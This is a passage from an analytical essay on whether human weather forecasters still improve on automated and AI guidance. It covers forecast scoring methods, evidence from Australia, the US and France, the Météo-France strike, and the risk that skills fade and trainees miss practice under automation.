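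But Novak and colleagues also compared the forecasters with an ensemble that software had corrected for bias. In 2012 there was no statistically significant difference between them, and the result was similar for extreme falls of three inches or more. A single raw model had been fairly easy to beat, because the forecasters could see several models, blend them and allow for their usual faults. By 2012 software could do the same. The forecasters also had more time, since their forecast came out five hours after the American global model's output but only one hour after the corrected ensemble. A manager who saw only the comparison with the raw model would have greatly overestimated what the forecasters added to the best guidance available.

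### An ordinary score and a score for extreme heat

For a forecast of a single number, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature, the usual score is the mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the forecast for day $i$, $y_i$ is the observed temperature and $n$ is the number of days. A lower score is better. Because the errors are squared, one error of four degrees counts as much as sixteen errors of one degree.

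The difficulty is that most days are ordinary. If forecasters improve the guidance in heatwaves but make it slightly worse the rest of the time, the two effects can cancel out. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, solved this by splitting the squared error into one part for temperatures below a chosen threshold $a$ and another for temperatures above it. Taggart, who works at the Australian Bureau, gives the upper part as a single equation, which is easier to follow case by case:

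$$S_a(x,y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x<a \text{ and } y<a\\[2pt] (y-a)^2 & \text{if } x<a\le y\\[2pt] (x-y)^2-(a-y)^2 & \text{if } y<a\le x\\[2pt] (x-y)^2 & \text{if } x\ge a \text{ and } y\ge a\end{cases}$$

$S_a$ is zero if the forecast and the observation are both below the threshold, and equals the full squared error if both are above it. If only one is above, $S_a$ is part of the squared error. The average of $S_a$ over all days, including the cool ones, is the threshold-weighted mean squared error.

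The table applies both scores to five invented days in an inland town, with a threshold of 40°C.

| Day | Observed | Guidance | Official | Squared error, guidance | Squared error, official | Score above 40°C, guidance | Score above 40°C, official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 27 | 27 | 29 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 31 | 31 | 33 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 38 | 39 | 41 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
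| Thursday | 42 | 39 | 41 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Friday | 45 | 42 | 44 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| **Mean** | | | | **3.8** | **3.8** | **2.6** | **1.4** |

The forecaster made no difference to the ordinary score over the week, but cut the error in extreme heat, as measured by the threshold-weighted score, by nearly half. The rest of the total error, from temperatures below 40°C, was 1.2 for the guidance and 2.4 for the official forecast. This service should probably leave the guidance alone on mild days and let the forecaster edit it when extreme heat is possible.

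The score treats Wednesday and Thursday differently for a practical reason. Suppose a council opens cooling centres if the forecast reaches 40°C, and a railway slows its trains at 41.5°C. Each loses out when the forecast and the real temperature fall on opposite sides of its trigger, and Taggart assumes that the loss grows with the distance between the trigger and the real temperature. The score adds up these losses for every possible trigger from 40°C upwards. Wednesday's official forecast of 41°C misled everyone with a trigger between 40 and 41°C. The real temperature was at least two degrees below their triggers, so the forecast's penalty is 5. The guidance of 39°C misled none of these users, so its penalty is zero.

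The same approach works for probabilities, which matters now that so much guidance comes from ensembles. Write $F(z)$ for the forecast probability that the temperature will be $z$ or lower, and let $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ equal 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The score is then

$$\text{twCRPS} = \int_a^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Calculating the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (twCRPS) amounts to adding up the Brier scores at every temperature above the threshold. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses it to compare an AI weather model's heavy-rain forecasts with those of a high-resolution physics-based model.

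### Why scoring only the extreme days misleads

A seemingly simpler method is to calculate the ordinary error only for days that reached 40°C. In the invented week, those days are Thursday and Friday, when the official forecast has a mean squared error of 1 and the guidance has 9. The forecaster still does better, so this example does not reveal a problem with the method.

Suppose a forecaster predicts 43°C every day of the year. The errors on Thursday and Friday are one and two degrees, so the mean squared error for those days is 2.5, far lower than the guidance's. The shortcut leaves out Monday, when this forecaster is 16 degrees too high. The threshold-weighted score includes Monday's false alarm, and over the five days it is 35.2 for this forecaster and 2.6 for the guidance.

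Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. If only disasters are scored, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Taggart gives an example that resembles the situation of a forecaster whose job depends on the result. An agency has an automated rainfall forecast and a more expensive one, whose makers see the automated forecast before issuing their own. The agency will scrap the expensive system unless it does better in heavy rain (at least 20 mm in an hour). If the agency scores only the hours when heavy rain fell, the makers should always forecast as though heavy rain were certain. If it scores the hours when either forecast reached 20 mm, they can bring an hour into the comparison by forecasting exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat the automated forecast. The agency can prevent both tricks by scoring only the hours when the automated forecast reached 20 mm,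 but then the automated system's developers can cap their forecasts at 19.9 mm so that no hours are scored.

The shortcut misleads even if everyone is honest. Suppose the temperature will reach 38°C if a sea breeze arrives and 44°C if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 41°C, which will be three degrees too low whenever the breeze doesn't arrive. An analyst who looks only at days that went above 40°C will find that the guidance is always too cool and that a forecaster who always adds two degrees improves it. The sample leaves out the 38°C days, when adding two degrees made the forecast worse.

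Taggart's score removes this bias, but extreme days are still rare, so one or two of them can dominate a season's result. An analyst who tries many thresholds may also find one at which people beat the model by luck, so a service should choose its threshold before looking at the scores.

### Australian results from 2016 to 2023

The Australian Bureau began developing its verification system, Jive, in 2015. Jive compares the official forecasts with AutoFcst, an automated version that forecasters could have issued unchanged. Loveday and colleagues express many of the differences in lead days. If the official forecast for three days ahead is as accurate as AutoFcst for two days ahead, the forecasters have gained one lead day. That is a large gain, since numerical weather prediction has historically improved by about one lead day per decade.

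In the earliest result, from the Northern Territory's dry season of May to September 2016, forecasters made the automated temperature forecasts less accurate by changing them. They didn't know this because they had no verification results. Once they and their managers saw the scores, the forecasters mostly left the automated temperature forecasts alone, and in the following seasons the official forecasts gained more than a day of skill at the shorter lead times.

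Forecasters elsewhere in Australia also came to rely on automated temperatures, but still adjusted them in extreme heat because they believed they could do better. Over the "Black Summer" bushfire season of December 2019 to February 2020, the official and automated maximum temperature forecasts had about the same mean squared error. The Bureau then applied Taggart's score, setting the threshold at each station to the 97th percentile of its climate record. By this measure, the forecasters gained about one day of lead time at the shorter lead times, and the difference was statistically significant for forecasts one to three days ahead.

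The forecasters were therefore right about extreme heat in 2019–20, but forecasters in the Northern Territory had been wrong about ordinary heat without knowing it. Forecasters' confidence was a poor guide to where they improved on the model.

Forecasters made their largest gain in the southwest of Western Australia, by correcting automated wind forecasts that were too low. The Bureau had calibrated these forecasts with a wind analysis contaminated by readings from third-party weather stations whose anemometers (the instruments that measure wind) stood at non-standard heights. Forecasters who had seen the bias in Jive raised the forecasts systematically, and in winter 2023 (June to August) they gained roughly one to two lead days at the shorter lead times.

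The forecasters improved on the guidance because someone had told them what was wrong with it, and software could also have made this routine correction. In a similar case, the automated rain probabilities were too low, so forecasters worked out the best correction for each region and applied it with an existing tool, which gained half a day to a full day of lead time. In both cases, people were correcting the guidance until its developers could fix it, and the gain should disappear once they did.

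The Bureau has already completed this process for mountain winds. Jive's scores showed that forecasters were greatly improving the wind forecasts for high peaks. Verification staff interviewed them about how they edited the forecasts, wrote similar steps into software and ran it on data from the summer of 2017–18. The software was more accurate than the old guidance and, five to seven days ahead, more accurate than the forecasters' official forecasts. Loveday and colleagues attribute this to consistency, because software makes the same change at every lead time, while a forecaster may not. The Bureau then upgraded the guidance, and the forecasters spent their time on other work.

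From then on, the forecasters' technique counted towards the guidance's accuracy, and their own measured contribution to mountain wind forecasts shrank. A low score for human editing may mean that people have nothing to add, or that developers have already automated what they used to add. A manager planning the next ten years would want to know which, because developers can only automate a technique that somebody has worked out.

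Heat may differ from wind and rain, because deciding when to depart from the guidance in a heatwave could require judgement about each case. But the Bureau's paper doesn't describe what the forecasters did, and they may just have added a degree or two whenever it was very hot, which would also be easy to automate. The heat result comes from a single summer. All the authors worked at the Bureau, and they chose examples to show how useful Jive had been, so we can't tell from them what share of all edits helped.

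The guidance has improved since then. ECMWF's two AI models, in operation since 2025, have outscored its physics-based forecasts on most measures, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter #187*. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) gives evidence that AI models also do better on extreme heat, which used to look like a natural weakness of models that learn from the past. That comparison did not include human forecasters. People might still gain a day of lead time over the newer guidance in a heatwave, but the 2019–20 results are not enough to assume so.

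### Rivers in California and Nevada

Some of the strongest recent claims that people improve on models come from river forecasting. *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-learning models with forecasts issued by the California Nevada River Forecast Center, whose forecasters adjust a conventional hydrological system called CHPS. Earlier studies had mostly tested machine learning on past data against simplified models. The comparison covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022 and lead times of 1 to 96 hours, according to Rebecca Owen's account in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine.

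Tran and colleagues found that the centre's forecasts were consistently better than machine learning, both for general river forecasts and for flood alerts. This held even when the machine-learning models received the weather that was later observed, while the centre relied on biased weather forecasts. The centre's forecasts also lost accuracy more slowly at longer lead times. Owen adds that the machine-learning models could do better at very short lead times, although their accuracy then declined quickly, so "consistently" probably describes the general pattern rather than every lead time.

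The comparison doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that human expertise in operational forecasting is irreplaceable, because the two sides differed in their river models as well as in whether people were involved. The centre's advantage could have come from its forecasters, from CHPS or from both. CHPS may, for example, have been better tuned to these rivers. The rainfall data don't explain the centre's advantage, because they favoured machine learning.

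As a hypothetical example, suppose the average error in the height of a flood crest is 30 centimetres for machine learning and 25 for the official forecast. If CHPS alone had an error of 40 centimetres, the forecasters reduced it by 15, which is why the centre beat machine learning. If CHPS alone had an error of 20 centimetres, the forecasters increased it by 5, and the centre won despite their changes. The published comparison would be the same in both cases.

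To separate the two, the centre would need to score CHPS without its forecasters. This is harder for river forecasts than for temperature forecasts, because a forecaster's changes stay in the model. If a forecaster raises the model's soil moisture on Monday, that changes the run Tuesday's forecaster starts from, so Tuesday's "unedited" guidance already contains human work. A fair comparison would need a second copy of the model, run alongside the first, that no forecaster edits. A better experiment would also give the machine-learning forecasts to forecasters and score the result, since a service that adopted machine learning would presumably keep its staff.

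A different neural network did much better against human forecasters. *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* describes a model that estimates the current state of a river's catchment from recent data and then predicts the flow. Its developers compared it with official US National Weather Service forecasts, which experts also produced with a physics-based model. The official forecasts were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, but the neural network was significantly better after that.

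This is almost the reverse of the Californian pattern, in which people did best at long lead times and machine learning could do better at very short ones. The two studies used different machine-learning models, which may explain the disagreement. Both also compare a person using one model with a different model on its own. A flood centre can't draw a general rule from either study about the lead times at which its forecasters are most useful, and would have to test this on its own rivers.

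### Hurricanes and AI guidance

The best current evidence on people and AI weather models comes from hurricane forecasting, because the US National Hurricane Center scores its official forecasts every year alongside the guidance its forecasters had. In 2025 it used AI models in real-time operations for the first time. The table gives the average error in the position of the storm's centre, in nautical miles (one is about 1.85 kilometres), for the official forecast and Google DeepMind's ensemble mean. The figures, from Cangialosi and colleagues, leave out the first two storms in the Atlantic and the first five in the eastern Pacific, when the DeepMind forecasts were not yet available.

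| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's short-range lead over the official forecast in the Atlantic as slight, but at 72 hours its error was 18% smaller. The official forecast was marginally better at 120 hours, based on only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, the two were level for the first day, but by 96 hours DeepMind's error was 27% smaller. The official Pacific forecasts were still the most accurate the centre had ever issued at most lead times. For Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, NOAA put the average five-day official error at about half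 the recent norm, with DeepMind's error comparable or slightly smaller.

In the forecasters' defence, nobody knew before the 2025 season that this model would perform best out of about a dozen, though it is easy to pick the best one afterwards. A forecaster who followed it in June, when it was new and unproven, might have been lucky or reckless.

That defence is weaker for 2026, when forecasters knew how well the model had done. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, scored the season up to 6 September across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind again had the most accurate tracks of any publicly available guidance. Its five-day track error was as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's. These figures cover only part of the season, but a forecaster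 who had copied DeepMind's track every time would have beaten the official forecast on average.

Part of the gap may be deliberate. The centre wants its forecasts to be steady as well as accurate, because a county can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. Its forecasters therefore move the track gradually until they are sure that a shift in the models' forecasts is real, and accept some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had a much smaller average error than the official ones, but its early forecasts swung back and forth while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had homed in on the storm's path faster. Average track error doesn't measure steadiness, so the centre separately measures how much each forecast changes from one issue to the next. From 2023 to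 2025, its official Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less than those of the five models and model blends it examined.

However, steadiness doesn't necessarily come from the human forecaster. Software can average successive model runs, much as the German weather service's developers smooth their flickering thunderstorm warnings. Recognising early that a sudden shift is real is harder, and a forecaster who missed the shift would still score well if steadiness were the only measure.

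People have done better against the models on intensity, the storm's maximum wind speed. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecast was about as accurate as DeepMind's at most lead times and more accurate than all the guidance at 12 and 96 hours. In the eastern Pacific it was clearly more accurate than DeepMind's, with an average error at 72 hours of 10.5 knots, compared with 12.9 for DeepMind. In early September 2026 the official forecast was still about as accurate as DeepMind's, but an older automated aid that blends several models and corrects their biases was the most accurate.

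Cangialosi and colleagues also credit forecasters with doing better than the models when a storm strengthens by at least 30 knots in a day. Failing to forecast this rapid strengthening is the most dangerous kind of error. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts caught more of these episodes than the models did. The finding is plausible but weaker than it looks. One comparison uses only cases in which rapid strengthening was happening or forecast, and another uses only storms that went through it, so both are open to the selection problem Taggart describes. The second comparison counts false alarms within those storms, but not in storms that never strengthened rapidly. Two of the three seasons also came before the centre used AI models.

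There is less evidence outside hurricane forecasting. Before Germany's weather service put its AICON model into operation, its forecasters compared it with other models almost every day. They found it very similar in quality to the physics-based model and useful in daily work, although it underestimated the heaviest rain in a few extreme situations, according to *AICON* (2026). They made this judgement without scores, as part of an effort to build their trust in the model and collect their feedback. It doesn't show whether they could improve on AICON by editing its forecasts.

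### Forecasts made without guidance

Every official forecast in these comparisons came from people who had seen the guidance, so the scores give almost no evidence of how well they would forecast without it. The official scores mostly rise and fall with the models' scores. At the Weather Prediction Center, the forecasters' yearly rainfall scores from 1993 to 2012 had a correlation of 0.91 with one American model's scores and 0.88 with another's. Novak and colleagues attribute the long rise in the forecasters' accuracy directly to better guidance.

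To measure independent ability, a service would need a third version of the forecast, which the forecaster writes before opening the guidance. Analysts could score it with the same formulas. For tomorrow's temperature, the forecaster might work from observations and weather charts. That would be unrealistic for a storm five days away, so a fairer test would remove only the best model, as an outage might.

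In a hypothetical weather service, the model's guidance for tomorrow's temperature has a mean squared error of 4.0, the official forecast 3.4, and the forecaster's unaided forecast 6.0. Ten years later, the error has fallen to 2.5 for the guidance and 2.2 for the official forecast, but has risen to 9.0 for the unaided forecast. The service records only the guidance and the official forecast, so its records show forecasts getting better every year and forecasters still improving on the model. If the guidance then fails one night, the public gets a forecast with an expected squared error of 9.0, 50% higher than it would have been ten years earlier.

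## How forecasting services have changed the job

If a weather service finds that its forecasters seldom improve on the computer guidance, it has a reason to stop them editing it. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology stopped its forecasters editing much of the forecast in 2019, and part of the US National Weather Service had been moving the same way for a decade. Both wanted forecasters to spend the time on dangerous weather and on advising the people who have to deal with it. Météo-France, the French national service, gave much the same reason for automating in 2023, and its forecasters went on strike within three months.

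### From edited grids to exceptions in Australia

Australian forecasters used to build the public forecast largely by hand. From 2008 they worked in the Graphical Forecast Editor, an American program that holds a forecast as a set of grids, one for each weather element and time. *The changing role of operational meteorologists* (Sturrock and Griffiths, 2020) describes the routine. Each forecaster covered one of seven regions, each roughly the size of a state. They started from the best model or blend of models and adjusted its temperatures, winds and rain for the next seven days. Their editing tools accounted for factors such as elevation and distance from the coast. The software then wrote the text forecast from the finished grids.

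When forecasters edited grids by hand, forecast rain could stop abruptly at a state border because the forecasters on either side had drawn it differently. Forecasters sometimes changed a grid only to make the software write the sentence they wanted, which made the published grid worse. Managers also began to ask whether the editing improved accuracy enough to justify the hours it took.

The alternative came from New South Wales, where managers worried about the workload of seven-day grids. *Streamlining the graphical forecast process* (Just and Foley, 2020) traces its history to 2012, when meteorologists there wrote FirstCutForecast, a program that filled in the grids for days five to seven from a bias-corrected blend of many models. Other offices hardly used it, and they had some good reasons. The first versions couldn't forecast thunderstorms, fog or frost, and labelled all rain "showers".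 A blend also blurs a front when the models disagree about its position, and forecasters feared that new guidance at every issue would make the forecast flip back and forth.

The Bureau's later verification work found that the automated grids were generally as good as the official ones and in many cases steadier. Developers added the missing weather types, and by the end of 2019 the seven offices were running the program about as often as New South Wales did. How often they ran it doesn't show how much forecasters changed its output afterwards.

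The Bureau called its new national procedure the Optimised Forecast Process. For forecasts three or more days ahead, forecasters load the automated grids and change them only if a change would matter enough. To decide, they rate how confident they are in the expected weather and how valuable it would be to change the grids, which depends on the effect on the community. The ratings lead to one of three results: no intervention, intervention recommended or intervention required. Forecasters record their reasons whenever they intervene. In 2019 these rules did not cover the first three days of the forecast, for which forecasters used their own judgement.

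The table gives examples from Sturrock and Griffiths.

| Situation | Confidence | Value of a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible tropical cyclone in six days | Unlikely | Extremely high | Recommended |
| Lesser event in six days | Unlikely | Anything lower | None |
| Thunderstorms over bushfires in three to four days | Likely | High to very high | Recommended or required |
| The same storms where there is no fire or drought | Likely | Low to moderate | None |

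In the bushfire example, which is a real case, forecasters in New South Wales and Queensland were busy on 8 October 2019 with fires that had flared up in hot, dry wind. They also had to check the automated forecast for 10 to 15 October. The models suggested 10–20 mm of rain over the burning areas on 11 and 12 October, which looked like good news for the fire crews. But the forecasters expected the rain to come from thunderstorms, so one place might get less than a millimetre and another well over 20. The storms would also bring lightning, which could start new fires, and severe gusts, which could drive existing fires in unpredictable directions.

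Forecasters in Queensland and New South Wales kept most of the automated guidance on the chance of rain but changed the thunderstorm forecast. Those in Queensland mainly redrew the areas where storms were likely, while those in New South Wales worked on how the forecast described the storms. Thunderstorms were widespread over the two days. Many places had around 10 mm of rain, and a few had up to 50 mm.

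Sturrock and Griffiths don't compare the accuracy of the unedited and edited forecasts, so the case is no evidence that editing improved accuracy. The automated rainfall forecast seems to have been about right. The forecasters added an explanation of what kind of rain it would be, and they made the published grids agree with what they were telling fire agencies and radio stations.

The last row of the table matters more for skill. Telling storm rain from steady rain is the same meteorological problem whether or not there is a fire, but under these rules forecasters work the distinction into the forecast only where it affects someone. This is a sensible use of time on a busy shift, but it means that customers' needs determine what forecasters practise. The Bureau expected even the thunderstorm edits to become less common, because it was planning automated guidance on the probability of thunderstorms.

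### The National Blend of Models in the United States

The US National Weather Service's 122 local forecast offices had each developed their own tools and habits in the same editing program, so their forecasts visibly disagreed at the borders between offices when anyone joined their grids into a national map. In 2008 the Central Region, which has 38 of the offices, set up a team of managers and union representatives to reduce these inconsistencies. The team found that a significant number of offices were ignoring the existing policy for days four to seven of the forecast.

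Over the next decade the team introduced a common starting point for those days, and later a program called ForecastBuilder, which produces a consistent set of grids. Many of the inputs can come from the Weather Service's National Blend of Models, which also corrects for bias. The result is close to the Australian one, but the American team tried each change in a few offices, asked forecasters what was wrong with it, altered the tools, and went back to a joint council of managers and union members before installing it across the region. Just and Foley, who worked for the American and Australian services respectively, think this approach won the forecasters' trust. In Australia, where managers led the change, forecasters had less say and took less interest, but the Bureau got every office to use the same process, which the Americans had not done by 2020.

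Some forecasters in both countries still disliked the new arrangement. They argued that a blend may do well over a year because it averages out the extremes, but asked, "what about for events that really mean something?" Just and Foley reply that the blend will show an extreme event if the models agree on it. Their reply doesn't address events on which the models disagree, and the Bureau's scores for the 2019–20 heatwaves suggest that the forecasters' concern had some merit.

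The evidence on what has happened since is less complete. The Bureau planned to replace its seven regional editing systems with a single national one by the end of 2021, so that a forecaster could follow a storm across a state border. Its forecasters were still correcting automated winds in the winter of 2023. American forecasters can now consult NOAA's AI models as well as the National Blend. This evidence does not include the share of grids that forecasters in either country still change in 2026, which is needed to estimate their practice share.

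### The dispute at Météo-France

In October 2023 Virginie Schwarz, the head of Météo-France, explained the French plan to a parliamentary committee in *Réponse au questionnaire adressé à Mme Virginie Schwarz*. Automation would relieve forecasters of production tasks so that they had more time for the most serious weather and for clients. People would work where Schwarz thought they were most useful, in advice, support and high-level expertise. The service had created posts for advisory meteorologists, and the titles of its seven regional forecasting centres in mainland France now included "safety and advice". Expert forecasters would keep full control of the Vigilance, France's colour-coded warnings.

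In mid-November, an automated system took over producing the symbols for rain, snow and storms on the public website and app. Days earlier, the union federation FNEE-CGT (2023) had warned that the app might contradict the Vigilance, since forecasters would contribute to the Vigilance but not to the app.

The worst errors that forecasters reported were in the mountains. François Giroux, a forecaster in Lyon and a CGT representative, told the magazine Outside that automated forecasts of the altitude at which rain turns to snow were regularly absurd there, and that they had differed that winter by up to 1,000 metres from what forecasters observed. With an error that large, snow can block a road in a village at 1,300 metres when the app had shown rain.

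Staff also complained that the new tool, Alpha, left them little room to change its forecasts, and that it made mistakes on days that should have been easy (The Connexion, *France's state weather forecasters on strike over automation errors*, 2024). The strike began on 5 February 2024, and the unions extended it, potentially into mid-April. In May, FNEE-CGT (2024) gave notice of another strike from 29 May to 15 July, saying that forecasts had got worse and that many staff were in great distress.

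One fairly modest demand in the union's notice for the earlier strike was that every product made from "raw" Alpha data, which no forecaster had checked, should carry a message saying so (FNEE-CGT, 2024). Forecasters evidently still checked some products.

It is hard to tell whether French forecasts got worse overall, because the unions gave examples rather than scores. A difference of 1,000 metres was the largest anyone had seen, so it is a poor guide to the average. Schwarz's answers don't settle the question either, because they date from before the switch. Schwarz reported that an orange or red warning had covered 98.6% of the most intense events in 2022, but that figure is for warnings, which remained the forecasters' job.

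The Australian case helps explain the anger. In October 2019, Australian forecasters could change the automated thunderstorm forecast if they disagreed with it, and the public and the fire agencies received the same forecast. Forecasters in France said they were answering complaints about a forecast they had little power to correct.

The unions also doubted that the time saved would go to advice. Météo-France had 3,409 posts in 2012 and 2,581 in 2022, a fall of about a quarter. Lionel Althuser, a union representative interviewed by Public Sénat (2022), counted 115 local sites in 2011 and 39 in 2022. Schwarz pointed out that the limit on posts had risen by 23 in 2023, after ten years of decline, and that the draft budget for 2024 added 25 more. But by March 2024 another union, FO Météo, was protesting against what it counted as the equivalent of 180 lost posts. The unions saw automation as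 a result of the earlier cuts. If they were right, much of the time it saved was not available for advising mayors, because the staff who might have done that work had already left.

The argument has since moved to AI. Sébastien Delecray, general secretary of FO Météo, told Lesur (2026) in *L’intelligence artificielle à Météo-France* that AI models find correlations in past data that remain largely a black box. Forecasters therefore find it hard to tell when a model is going wrong.

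### Whether an adviser still has to forecast

Managers in all these services believe that forecasters do more good by advising people than by producing forecasts. Just and Foley argue that emergency managers and others want more help with decisions than a forecast grid can give them, so the need for forecasters is "higher than ever". The emergency managers in the Oklahoma trials would probably agree, since they gave the forecasters' written explanations the highest marks for importance.

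In the Met Office paper *Towards a Future Forecast Process*, Ramsdale (2024) notes that forecasters now receive far more data than they can look at, so they rely on familiar sources that may not be the best ones. Machine learning could search all the data and flag hazards, along with the places and times that need a person's attention. Forecasters would then spend less time making products and more time on decisions that need a forecaster.

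The Met Office issues nearly 300 text products. When it tested AI on one of them, the Shipping Forecast, the better of two methods matched the forecasters' exact words 62% of the time. This measure is crude, because a different word may be just as correct, but 62% is hardly good enough for a bulletin that sailors rely on. The Met Office says it has no current plans to use AI to produce the forecast operationally. It expects forecasters' work to change as it did when computers arrived in the 1960s.

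The Met Office says its meteorologists will still validate model output and assess uncertainty, so they will do more than present a finished product. Its *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* (2026) adds that they will continue to fine-tune the details of forecasts.

The American forecaster Neil Stuart and several colleagues, who had written about the future of human forecasters in 2006, took a similar position in 2022. They thought more automation was inevitable and that people would remain a vital part of forecasting. They wanted universities to teach computing, ensemble forecasting, decision support and communication, and they urged forecasters to help develop the new tools.

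The opposing view is that advice is only as good as the adviser's own analysis. Some of the people who helped automate the work hold this view. Sturrock and Griffiths, both from the Australian Bureau, write that meteorologists "will always need time to understand the forecast" if they are to help customers. They call it essential to keep this traditional task even as edits become rarer.

Suppose a fire controller asks whether a wind change could reach a fire before the crews withdraw at three o'clock. The model guidance predicts the change at five. An adviser who has read only the guidance will answer that the crews have two hours to spare, perhaps with a probability from the ensemble. An adviser who has been following the weather may have noticed that the wind at a coastal station changed an hour earlier than the model predicted, and will tell the controller to get the crews out sooner.

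Few people on either side would defend the first adviser, but the two sides disagree about how someone becomes the second. Sturrock and Griffiths think that examining the forecast is enough, provided forecasters have the time. The forecasters who objected to automation in Just and Foley's account want to make the forecast themselves, partly because they think in terms of a definite sequence of weather, with a front in a particular place, and a blend blurs that sequence. Some also felt that giving up the grids meant giving up the work they had dreamed of doing. That loss is real, but it doesn't show that their advice would get worse.

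Forecasters can also easily cut short their examination of a forecast. An unedited grid looks the same whether the forecaster studied it for twenty minutes or clicked past it, and a short-staffed manager will see nothing wrong with clicking past it. Editing was slower, but it forced forecasters to look at the grid.

### The entry-level problem

This disagreement matters most for newcomers. In October 2019, the Australian forecasters were able to compare the automated rain forecast with their own expectation because they had years of experience making forecasts by hand. A newcomer to an automated office has to learn what to expect some other way.

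Trainees used to learn from routine forecasting. A trainee who set tomorrow's temperatures for a few inland towns had to commit to a number and found out the next day how wrong it was. After enough ordinary days, they knew which valley the model made too warm and on what kind of night. Trainees learned in a similar way from quality control. Someone who has checked hundreds of suspicious readings knows what a faulty rain gauge looks like and is less likely to dismiss a genuine cloudburst as an error. This work was dull and mistakes usually did little harm, which made it suitable for beginners and the obvious thing to automate.

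Suppose a trainee works 180 shifts a year and edits five days of the forecast on each. That makes 900 attempts a year, each with an outcome to learn from. If only one forecast in twenty now qualifies for intervention, 45 attempts are left. These are also the hardest and most consequential forecasts, which a supervisor would be least willing to leave to a beginner.

Australia's process, at least in its 2019 form, still gave beginners a chance to learn, because forecasters used their own judgement for the first three days. The reasons forecasters must record for each intervention would also make good teaching material. Ramsdale's proposal might make learning harder. Ramsdale says that forecasters start with the broad pattern of the atmosphere and work down to local detail, and become highly adept at recognising types of weather. Software that highlights the hazards first would save an experienced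 forecaster time, but a trainee who started from its list could miss the broad pattern altogether. The researchers are developing this software using an archive of past warnings, so it draws on the judgement of forecasters who learned without it.

Retirement makes the problem more urgent. Schwarz told the committee that nearly 200 people, about one in thirteen of Météo-France's staff, would retire in 2023, and that the service therefore had to recruit and train many people and pass on skills. It was losing many of its most experienced people in the same year that it automated the routine forecast. It also regraded more than 500 posts from technician to engineer, including marine, aviation and avalanche forecasting posts. The change reflected more demanding work, but it may also have left fewer junior posts for people starting out.

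Services are also changing their training. Met Office staff are taking courses in data science, and the Met Office's *Next generation of weather experts get to work on new training* (2026) announced a postgraduate route for future operational meteorologists. Data science should help forecasters understand why a model fails, but it is less likely to teach them how weather usually develops, which they would need to know if the model were unavailable.

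People in other public services have noticed the same difficulty. At a panel on AI in March 2026, a speaker named Barth warned that experienced professionals may use AI to work faster while newer entrants risk skipping essential learning (Think Digital Partners, 2026). Barth thought each person was responsible for resisting laziness. That advice wouldn't help a trainee in an Australian forecast office, who leaves the ordinary grids alone because the procedure requires it.

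## How skills fade or are never learned

A trainee who never edits the ordinary grids may not learn to forecast them, and a veteran who stops editing them may forget how. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described both problems in chemical plants and similar industries, where designers had automated normal running and expected people to take over when something went wrong.

### What operators lose by watching

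An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs manual skill to steady the process, knowledge to work out what has gone wrong, and an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge argued that merely watching the system undermines all three.

Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with a few small actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing around the target. According to Bainbridge, physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how far to adjust a control and when. A veteran who has spent years monitoring may therefore overshoot like a beginner. Overshooting also makes the original fault harder to find, because the operator can't tell whether a swinging temperature comes from the plant or from their own corrections. Operators usually have to take over when the plant is already behaving strangely, which takes more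 skill than normal running.

Knowledge fades because people easily retrieve only what they use often. Bainbridge's example was a school subject you passed an exam in and haven't thought about since. Operators also develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens, so they won't understand or remember much of what they learn in a classroom. After years of accepting the model's guidance, a forecaster who knows that cold air collects in valleys on clear nights may not think of it when the model misses a frost.

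The operator's running picture of the plant, which Bainbridge called working storage, consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already made, not raw readings. It takes time to build, so people who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine hasn't had that time. Even someone who has lost no skill can lack this picture, but half an hour at the controls may be enough to build it, whereas lost knowledge may take months to rebuild.

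Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, a plant's good record in its first years of automation is weak evidence that it will be safe once those operators retire. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely get to practise on a real fault.

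Computers that advise people instead of replacing them don't necessarily solve the problem. An operator who follows a computer's advice, Bainbridge wrote, gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'", and the same is true of a forecaster who accepts the guidance. Some operators evidently minded, since at one plant Bainbridge knew of, they switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were there to stop them.

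The paper is mostly argument. It draws on a few earlier studies of process operators but gives no estimate of how fast skills fade or how much practice would keep them.

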